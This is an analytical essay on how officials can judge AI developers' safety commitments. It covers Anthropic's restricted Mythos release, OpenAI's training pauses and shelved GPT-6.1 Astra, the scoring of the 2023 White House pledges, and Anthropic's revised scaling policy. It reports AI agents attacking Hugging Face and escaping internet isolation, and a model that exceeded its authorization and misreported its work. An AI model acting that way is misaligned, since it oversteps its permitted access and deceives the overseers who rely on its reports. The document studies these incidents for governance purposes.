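By April 2026, Anthropic had far more to lose. On April 7 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was strikingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and declined to put it on general sale. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, notes that the 244-page system card was Anthropic's first for a model it wasn't selling commercially.

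Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, describes the aim as giving defenders a head start before less responsible actors had equivalent models. The independent developer Simon Willison found this persuasive and published a post on announcement day titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). NineTwoThree reports that an unauthorised group reached the model that same day through a contractor's access, which, if true, reflects on Anthropic's security more than on its intentions.

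Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version for general use with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version.

A nine-week delay can cost a developer a lot of money. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI quoted in Willison (2026), argues that a developer has only a few months to earn good margins on a frontier model before competitors catch up, and that each week of delay shortens that period. If rivals needed six months to match Mythos, nine weeks would be about a third of that time. Ball was discussing limits that the government wanted, but a developer loses the same sales whoever orders the delay.

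Anthropic could recover some of the money from its partners. The website claudefa.st lists the partners' price as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that models process). That is two and a half times the price that *Behold Mythos!*, another article from The Batch, reports for Fable 5. Anthropic also kept selling its older models throughout.

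In return, Anthropic gained time to build safeguards, working relationships with the security teams of other large companies, and enormous publicity. The publicity weakens the signal even if Anthropic never sought it. In the earlier example, the uncommitted developer wouldn't accept a delay that cost it 100 when being believed was worth only 70. Suppose announcing a dangerous model also brings either developer attention worth 40. The uncommitted developer's net cost falls to 60, which is less than the 70 it gains from being believed, so it holds its model back too and officials can no longer tell the two developers apart.

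An uncommitted company with the same model would probably have restricted something, since a wave of break-ins traced to its product would have been ruinous. But it might have chosen a less expensive restriction, such as launching to the public immediately with hastily built filters on hacking requests. Anthropic's decision to wait is therefore some evidence of commitment, if it had the computing power to serve the public in April.

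### The charge of hype

The sharpest criticism came from an unnamed participant in Project Glasswing, who said in the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) that some of Anthropic's public statements "were exaggerated". He said it was wrong to suggest that someone could make the model hack critical systems with a single command, and called it "just a model that can do coding tasks better" than its predecessors. He thought Anthropic was presenting itself as the one company the public could trust with a frightening technology, and that Glasswing might become a standard for everyone else.

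Anthropic replied that there is always a lag between the release of a new model and the repair of the flaws it can find, and that Glasswing allowed time for the repairs. A spokeswoman pointed to an update published a month into the project, according to which Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of the most serious kinds in important software. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 issues in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

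The Mozilla figure is the best evidence in this exchange, because Mozilla can confirm or deny it and has no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. It isn't a controlled comparison, since Mozilla may have searched harder the second time and the two browser versions differ. The total of 10,000 comes from Anthropic. Unlike most commentators, the critic had used the model, but officials couldn't find out who he was or whether his employer competes with Anthropic.

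Both sides could be right. A model may find hundreds of real bugs in a browser and still need skilled people to turn them into an attack on a power grid. In that case, the restriction was sensible, but some of the language about it was too dramatic.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes safety as a "veneer" that Anthropic has used to market itself. She says its policies have focused on future catastrophes and neglected harm from current products, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Officials can't use bug counts to judge this criticism, because even a company that is sincere about catastrophic cyberattacks may neglect everyday harms. They need to ask which dangers a developer will spend money to prevent.

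The government's reaction counts against the simplest version of the marketing theory. On 12 June it imposed an export control directive that suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, because it feared that attackers would use the models. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic lost foreign customers for 18 days over a danger it had publicized. That doesn't prove its warnings were sincere, because it may not have expected the directive, but exaggeration is riskier now that companies know officials may act on a frightening announcement.

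### Holding back at the government's request

Later delays are harder to interpret because the US government began asking for them. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an executive order of 2 June asked companies to submit models voluntarily for safety testing 30 days before general release. The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

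Later that month OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the government's request. *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*, by Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati, describes growing confusion in the industry about what the government expected to review. OpenAI's compliance shows that it didn't want a fight with the administration, but policymakers can infer very little from it about what the company would have done if nobody had asked.

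Fear of a future order can delay a release, just as a request can. In R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, the policy analysts Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer predict that unexplained export controls "will make companies slow-walk new models". Their complaint is about lost innovation, but such delays also make it harder for officials to judge developers' intentions. If a government punishes launches unpredictably, developers will delay more of them, and fewer of those delays will reflect their own concern for safety. The restriction of Mythos Preview is better evidence of its developer's intentions partly because it came eight weeks before the June order.

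### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. On 1 September it rated its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, and limited access to the model's full cyber functions to a small group of testers. Later that month it paused training again and shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

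The limits on GPT-6 Astra probably cost the least. OpenAI could sell the model for office work, science and ordinary programming while refusing advanced hacking requests, so it lost only some security customers. A company that cared only about avoiding lawsuits would also have wanted these limits.

OpenAI paused training in September after an agent that should have had no internet access reached an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI then had other agents attack its training environments, and that they found weaknesses in almost every service with some internet connection. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October after 11 days.

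OpenAI's eleven-day pause in training its most capable models was a loss in a close race, but a company with no commitment to safety would also have had strong reasons to accept it. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Another escape in the same month could have led to lawsuits and new laws, and the pause also gave OpenAI time to repair its security.

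Outsiders couldn't observe the pause as they could a late launch. OpenAI described the restart in a post on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The coverage also leaves it unclear how soon the pause followed the escape. An 11-day pause that ended on 1 October began around 20 September, but NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September. That date may well be an error in a syndicated report. If it is correct, OpenAI kept training for over two weeks after the escape, and officials would have to judge the pause much less favourably.

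OpenAI's decision to keep frontier training off the internet after the restart may reveal more about its intentions, because the block makes training less convenient every day, even after public attention fades, and an inspector could check it. However, OpenAI says it will keep the block until it considers its safeguards adequate, which leaves it free to decide when to lift it.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model failed to meet safety standards. OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

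Exceeding instructions and misreporting the results are safety faults, but they are also product faults, because a business won't keep paying for an assistant that does these things. Suppose a committed developer would certainly shelve such a model and an uncommitted one would do so 70 percent of the time. If OpenAI shelves one, an official who started with a 50 percent belief that the company is committed should raise it only to about 59 percent.

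The loss also turned out to be small. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. The new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percent on one test of agents' work, at less than a third of the cost, according to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). If OpenAI knew in September that a better and cheaper successor was coming, skipping a version was an easy decision.

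GPT-6.2 Astra also has a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, and it is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters. The September cancellation therefore did not mean that OpenAI would stop at a certain level of danger. Officials would need the results of the same tests on both versions to find out whether the company fixed the faults it had named.

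### Telling the explanations apart

A developer may keep a model off the market out of caution, for publicity, for lack of computing power, for fear of liability or because of government pressure. These reasons leave different evidence, most of it inside the company.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What officials had at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | Release conditions that the company wrote before testing, and a launch that waited until the model met them | System cards and public statements, all from the developer |
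| Publicity | Claims that shrink when outsiders check them, or internal plans that put the announcement ahead of the repairs | For Mythos, Anthropic's bug counts and Mozilla's fixes, a few weeks after the announcement |
| Scarce computing power | Access that widens when new chips arrive, with no change in safeguards | List prices, but no figures on spare capacity |
| Fear of liability | Legal advice, or restrictions only on harms that victims could trace to the company | Public knowledge of the July attack, but no access to the lawyers' advice |
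| Government pressure | Written requests that predate the company's decision | The June order and directive, plus press reports of private requests |

Scarce computing power is the hardest of these to rule out for Mythos Preview. A developer short of chips has its own reason to sell an expensive model to a few customers at a high price. The price partners pay is consistent with that, but also with a company charging what large customers will pay for something rare. Anthropic could settle the question by showing an auditor how much computing capacity it had free in April and how much a public launch would have needed.

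Officials would learn most about why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 from dated documents. If a test report led managers to cancel a launch they had been preparing for, that would be evidence that they acted out of caution. A commercial motive would seem more likely if the schedule already had GPT-6.2 replacing GPT-6.1 within weeks. In September, officials had OpenAI's brief explanation and some newspaper reports.

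Several motives usually operate together, and it is more useful for an official to ask which will still apply to the next model than to look for the true one. A chip shortage ends when the new data centre opens, and pressure from Washington can end with a change of policy, as Anthropic found on 30 June. Fear of liability lasts as long as victims can trace the harm and sue. Only a developer's own concern for safety would lead it to hold back a model when it has plenty of chips, faces no government pressure and could not be proved to have caused the damage.

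In April, officials could have asked Anthropic for a short, dated list of the conditions under which it would sell a Mythos-class model to the public. The list would have revealed no trade secrets. In June, they could have compared the list with the safeguards in Fable 5 to see whether the model had met the conditions or the company had relaxed them.

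## The 2023 White House commitments, scored

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to make safety promises. Eight more AI companies followed that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple joined in July 2024.

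The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments. The companies promised to attack their own models in tests (known as red-teaming), to share information about dangers with governments and each other, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, to publish what their models can and can't do, to research risks to society, and to apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

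Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept their promises. Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day the commitments were announced that some of them called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The document has no deadlines or penalties. It describes the promises as a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended to keep them until such rules took effect.

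The July text also applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market. A company whose next model only matched GPT-4 could argue that the commitments didn't cover it. The September version instead applied to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

### Eight promises, 480 judgements

Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provided the first comprehensive scoring. The four researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. They applied these to 16 companies, which required 480 judgements.

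The researchers used only what the companies had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them scored every item separately and gave a source for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta both had 67. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

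OpenAI leads Anthropic by one indicator out of 30. The two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company, so that gap is too small to be meaningful to an official. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is large enough to be meaningful.

The six top scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten. Some of that gap comes from the scoring method, because membership could earn a company two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that circulates sensitive information about risks. Two points out of 30 are about 7 percentage points, so they explain at most a fifth of the gap.

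Companies also got points for promises that didn't apply to them. Anthropic made no audio or image generators, so the researchers gave it all four points for labelling AI-generated content. Without those four indicators its score would be 77 percent instead of 80. Nvidia's would fall further, from 50 percent to 42.

### Scoring the promise to protect model weights

Companies scored worst on the third commitment, a promise to invest in protecting unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards.

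Wang and colleagues turned this promise into three indicators. A company had to show that it kept its model weights in a secure environment, ran a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to the weights to staff who needed them for their jobs. General statements about good cybersecurity did not count, and neither did restrictions on access to data or code.

Anthropic and OpenAI each scored two out of three. Anthropic earned the first point by describing controls specifically for protecting weights, such as requiring two people to approve access. It earned the second by mentioning an insider risk programme in its safety framework. It missed the third because it discussed tools for managing access in the framework without saying that they applied to weights. OpenAI earned the first and third points for its secure research environments and its internal authorisation service, but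 the researchers found no evidence of an insider risk programme.

Salesforce sells insider-threat detection to customers, but it scored zero because it had not said that it used such detection to protect its own AI. Nvidia scored zero for much the same reason. At least one of the two companies probably uses its own security products, but a reader couldn't tell from their public documents.

The paper reports an average score for this commitment of 17 percent in its summary, with 11 companies at zero, and 23 percent in its results section. The difference comes from Palantir, which did not develop frontier models as far as the researchers knew. Palantir gets all three points by default in the detailed tables but is counted as a zero in the lower average. Its total score is 37 or 47 percent, depending on that choice. Neither total is good evidence of how Palantir handles model weights, since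 it may have had none to protect.

### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence that the company had done what it promised. The company may have done nothing, acted without disclosing it, or described its actions too vaguely to count. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge all this and argue that companies that make public promises should show the public what they did.

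How much an official can infer from a zero depends on how likely companies are to disclose the practice. Suppose that 70 out of 100 companies run an insider-threat programme, but only 40 percent of those mention it, because they don't want to help thieves. Then 28 companies score one and 72 score zero. Of those 72, 42 have a programme, so an official who assumed that a zero meant "not done" would be wrong about most of them.

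A company that offers rewards for reporting flaws normally publicises them, since a reward that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. If 70 out of 100 companies offer rewards and 90 percent of those publicise them, 37 companies score zero, and only 7 of those have a scheme. Eight of the 16 signatories scored zero on this commitment, and their zeros are stronger evidence of inaction than the zeros for model weights are. However, a company may invite selected researchers privately, and Wang and colleagues did credit Anthropic for an invitation-only scheme.

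A point shows only that a company described a practice, and the researchers did not check the description against any outside source. They also gave credit for a good step even when the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

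The score measures what companies disclose, and it reflects their conduct only as far as the disclosures are complete and true. It is even less direct evidence of their intentions. All 16 companies published what their models could do, but a company with no interest in safety would do that too, because it helps sell the product. A company that cares only about money would also have good reason to protect its model weights, which the White House text calls core intellectual property.

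The companies gave themselves higher scores than the researchers gave them. Meta said it had met its commitment to share information because it had published material about its models, but Wang and colleagues wanted evidence of sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce claimed credit for a reward scheme but had not said that the scheme covered its AI systems.

### From high scores in 2024 to conduct in 2026

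Four of the six top scorers later retreated from other promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have replaced it with anything durable. The institute doesn't grade the other two top scorers, Microsoft and Amazon.

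High scorers aren't necessarily less trustworthy than low scorers, because companies that make more pledges have more to weaken or break. But OpenAI's score of 83 percent would have been a poor forecast of its later conduct.

None of the eight White House commitments required a company to hold back a dangerous model or stop training one. A company could score 100 percent without giving up a sale, so the scores did not show what it did when safety cost it money.

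The promises also left gaps that mattered more as the technology changed. The red-teaming commitment covered major public releases. OpenAI earned all three red-teaming points in 2024, yet it told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of its model had finished only after broad internal use, which is consistent with the 2023 wording. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also began inside a developer, not with a product on sale.

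The scores did have some predictive value. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also took the top three places in the institute's 2026 ranking, so the companies that documented their safety work well in 2024 were still doing so two years later.

### How the other indices grade

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index roughly twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. They considered 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

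Besides company documents, the evidence included news reports, safety benchmark results, and survey answers from five of the nine companies. The experts could therefore penalize a company for things it would never advertise. They marked Meta down, for example, for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which helps explain why it got two-thirds of the points in the White House scoring but a D+ here.

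The experts used more evidence but still relied on the companies. The institute says it cannot independently verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It set no fixed weights within each area, which gave the experts a lot of discretion, and it keeps their individual grades confidential. An official who disagrees with a grade therefore can't trace it to a particular judgement, as he can with the 480 scores.

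Goldman's advice to look at experts' interests applies to graders too. The institute wants stricter control of AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists agree it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. One of the seven experts founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A company could lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy, although these interests don't make the grades wrong.

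University researchers run a narrower assessment, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It scores companies on 100 indicators of openness, and the December 2025 edition covers 13 companies (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The average score was 40 out of 100, down markedly from the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), which singles out secrecy about training data and environmental impact.

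Some of the fall may come from changes to the index. The researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. Suppose nine established companies averaged 50 and four newcomers averaged 20. The overall average would be 41, even if none of the nine had become more secretive. An official who wants to know whether companies are becoming more secretive should compare the same companies on the same indicators.

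*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discloses that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. The team finalised the scores before he started there, and his colleague Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. Klyman and Bommasani also worked on the White House scoring, so the two projects are not fully independent of each other.

| Scoring | Who grades | Evidence | Main result |
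|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Four university researchers | Companies' own public documents, to December 2024 | Average of 53 percent, OpenAI first |
| Future of Life Institute | Seven experts chosen by the institute | Public documents, news, benchmarks and a company survey, to June 2026 | No grade above C+, Anthropic first |
| Wan and colleagues | University researchers | Companies' disclosures, on 100 indicators | Average of 40 out of 100 |

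The results differ most where the graders measured different things. The Future of Life Institute gives Anthropic a B+ for sharing information and praises it for publishing the instructions that shape its models' behaviour. The Stanford researchers focus much more on how a company built its model, which a developer can keep secret even if it publishes those instructions. The institute's index is the most useful of the three for judging intentions because the institute at least tries to count conduct, but the White House scoring is better for checking whether a company published a particular document.

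### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories overlapped with the White House group but also included xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.ai. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

That promise specified a document and a deadline, so anyone could check whether it was kept. Seven of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had signed. By June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published a framework, but Mistral and Z.ai had not.

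The quality of the frameworks is harder to score. The institute's experts graded the five from B- for Anthropic to D for xAI. One expert called xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding because the company had not said who would make the decision when a model crossed one. A yes-or-no check would still count xAI as having kept its promise. SaferAI, a nonprofit, publishes its own ratings of the frameworks, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so any agreement between the two would be only partly independent.

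Other parts of the Seoul text are much looser. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) examines a promise to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate". Companies also promise to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where releasing information would be disproportionately risky or commercially harmful. Each company decides what is appropriate or disproportionate, so it would be very hard to prove that one had broken a promise.

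Belfield suggests that before training begins, a developer could report facts such as the expected start and end dates, the amount of computing power, the expected level of danger, which outside testers it has hired and how many weeks they will have. Sensitive details could go only to the government. Officials could also check these facts against one another, because a model's abilities depend fairly predictably on the computing power, data and time that went into it. If a company reported an enormous training run but predicted a harmless model, officials would have reason to question the prediction. After release, they could check whether the testers got the number of weeks reported.

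### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

On 5 July 2023, sixteen days before the White House announcement, OpenAI said it was setting up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over the next four years.

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. The number made the pledge sound precise, but many people remembered it as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power, which would be much more. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by that date and used 1,000 units over the following four years. The pledge would amount to 20 units, or 2 percent of what the company used, while a fifth of everything it used would be 200 units.

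OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn reported that month that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. He cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team.

Sam Altman gave the company's clearest public answer on 1 August 2024, after a group of senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge. He wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company, as it had said in July 2023. This changed the original promise in two ways. The 20 percent was no longer a share of the computing resources OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which could make the promise larger. But company-wide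 "safety efforts" can include filters and misuse monitoring that a commercial product needs anyway, which could make the promise far easier to keep.

Officials can't tell from public evidence whether OpenAI broke the original pledge. The reports came from unnamed insiders, OpenAI published no usage figures, and the pledge's four-year period runs until July 2027. Read literally, the pledge allowed the company to use none of the promised computing power in the first year and catch up later. That reading is hard to take seriously because OpenAI closed the team, though researchers elsewhere in the company could have continued the work.

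An insincere company could have made the same pledge, because the pledge helped attract researchers who cared about safety, and only people inside OpenAI could see who was using the chips. A sincere company might also have made it, then found after ChatGPT's success that it needed every chip it had to serve customers.

### Wording a promise that officials can check

Wang and colleagues draw three recommendations from their scoring. A commitment should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show the company has met it. It should also fit the company's business; a firm without models, for example, shouldn't be asked to protect model weights. Finally, it should come with public reporting, such as a report after six months on what the company did about each promise. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists the actions it has taken on each of its commitments, but note that such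 a page doesn't prove the commitments were met.

The 20 percent pledge could have followed this advice without revealing many secrets.

| Part of the pledge | What it left open | Wording that someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the computing power "secured to date" | The total, and whether chips on order counted | A fixed number of chip-hours, given confidentially to an auditor |
| Over four years | How much the team would get before the last year | A minimum for each year |
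| The work it would support | Whether ordinary product safety counted | A named team or a list of projects, with product filters excluded |
| Proof | Everything | An auditor reads the usage logs and publishes a yes or no every July |

In the example above, OpenAI owed 20 units over four years. If it had also owed at least 5 a year, a team that had received only 1 unit by July 2024 would have had a documented shortfall of 4. Senators could have asked about that shortfall without relying on anonymous employees, and if the press was wrong, OpenAI could have cleared itself by producing the auditor's report. The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on outside auditors, but officials will still need promises specific enough for an auditor to test.

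A sincere company may have good reasons to resist such terms. Research priorities change, and a team may not be able to use its full allocation sensibly in the first year. The promise could let the company change the terms if it announces the change and its reasons beforehand. That is less reassuring than a promise the company can't change, but officials would hear from the company before it scaled back its commitment.

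A company could also game a precise target, just as it could game a count of safety staff. For example, a team that had to use 5 units a year could run pointless experiments to fill its quota. An auditor could make this harder by also recording how many requests for computing power the team made and how many its managers refused. OpenAI's insiders complained about such refusals, which the usage total alone would not have shown.

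## Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic went further than the White House commitments when it published a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, when competition was much fiercer.

### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind such promises, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. In an if-then commitment, a developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous, tests for it, and promises to pause work if the model has it and particular safeguards aren't in place.

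Karnofsky's main example is a model that can coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Once a model can give a malicious user a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model so securely that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both shouldn't deploy the model or even keep a copy.

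Testing for the capability is the hard part. The most direct test would be to give people with no relevant training some basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a group that had only textbooks and search engines. Nobody can run that experiment, and a version with a harmless substitute is slow and expensive, so developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these probably couldn't help a novice make the weapon. A pass is harder to interpret, because the model may have memorised similar questions and real weapons work is much harder than a quiz. Developers can allow for this by setting the trigger below the level of capability they consider dangerous.

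People who doubt that AI will become dangerous and people who worry that it will can both accept a commitment like this, since it restricts a developer little unless the dangerous capability appears. Signing it is therefore poor evidence of a company's intentions. A developer that doesn't intend to pause can sign too, then change the terms if a model gets close to that capability.

### From version 1.0 to version 3.4

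The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

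Anthropic loosened the terms around that promise well before it dropped the promise itself. Anthropic (2026) gives the history on its website. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six and dropped the requirement for a sixfold buffer between tested models and the danger threshold. Anthropic also admitted that its latest tests had been three days late and that some of them weren't designed to establish the buffer. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. In May it stopped requiring its next security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders.

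Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons were good. For example, teams that must test every three months may well test badly. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research, so not every change loosened the policy. But an official who read only the headline promise would have missed how often Anthropic had changed the conditions under which it applied.

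Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026. The old promise appears in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), and PC Gamer quotes the company's 2023 explanation of it. The new wording below comes from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Subject | Old wording | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and release | A commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep the risk acceptable (version 2.2) | On the safeguards it recommends to the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
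| Pausing | "temporarily pause training of more powerful models if our AI scaling outstrips our ability" to follow safety procedures (2023) | Delay when ahead of everyone, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |

Anthropic replaced the pledge partly with disclosure. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must state how much danger remains after safeguards and why the benefits justify it. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals it describes as public targets and "not hard commitments". Some are quite specific. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one, due by 1 January 2027, to find ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding such flaws. Anthropic reported that it had met the goal in October, based on its own comparison.

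The rest of the replacement is a set of promises that depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it will match their safeguards, and delay if it has to.

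Anthropic will also try to copy a rival's better safeguard if that costs no more than it cost the rival, but it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

None of this covers a close race against a careless competitor, the situation Anthropic says it rewrote the policy to prepare for. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

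Anthropic calls the difficulty a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stops while others carry on with weak protections, those others set the pace and the developer that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this hadn't happened yet. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

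The reasoning is respectable. In Gan's model of three racing labs, for example, one lab's restraint doesn't slow the race. But an uncommitted company would give the same explanation, so officials can't use it to tell whether a company is committed.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded from this that no developer's safety promises are worth anything. He asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

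Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has since listed the rewrite, along with $500 billion in deals for computing power, among his reasons for doubting the company. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of decisions that involved sacrifices, including the Mythos delay and very strict filters on biology. Zvi accepts that the sacrifices were substantial but thinks that in several cases circumstances forced the decision.

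"Broke" is a little strong, since Anthropic openly amended a policy it had always described as open to amendment. The timing is awkward, though. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said the possibility was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to write a detailed case about the risk of models pursuing their own goals, which is far less than a pause. Still, the company changed the policy as that obligation was getting closer.

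### What keeping the promise would have cost

Whether the promise could bind Anthropic depended on the chance of being caught breaking it, the penalty for doing so, and the time Anthropic would gain by not pausing. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei thinks the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Anthropic could therefore have lost its place at the front by pausing for three months.

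The chance of being caught was 100 percent, since Anthropic announced the change itself. Whether the promise held therefore depended on the penalty, and no regulator or contract imposed one. Suppose avoiding a future pause was worth 100 to the company and the harm from criticism was 20. The company would then gain by breaking the promise, even though detection was certain. The 20 could be too low, because Amodei says many recruits joined Anthropic for its responsible practices, and some of them may have been dismayed. Investors do not seem to have been deterred, since nine months later they valued the company at $2 trillion on its first day of trading.

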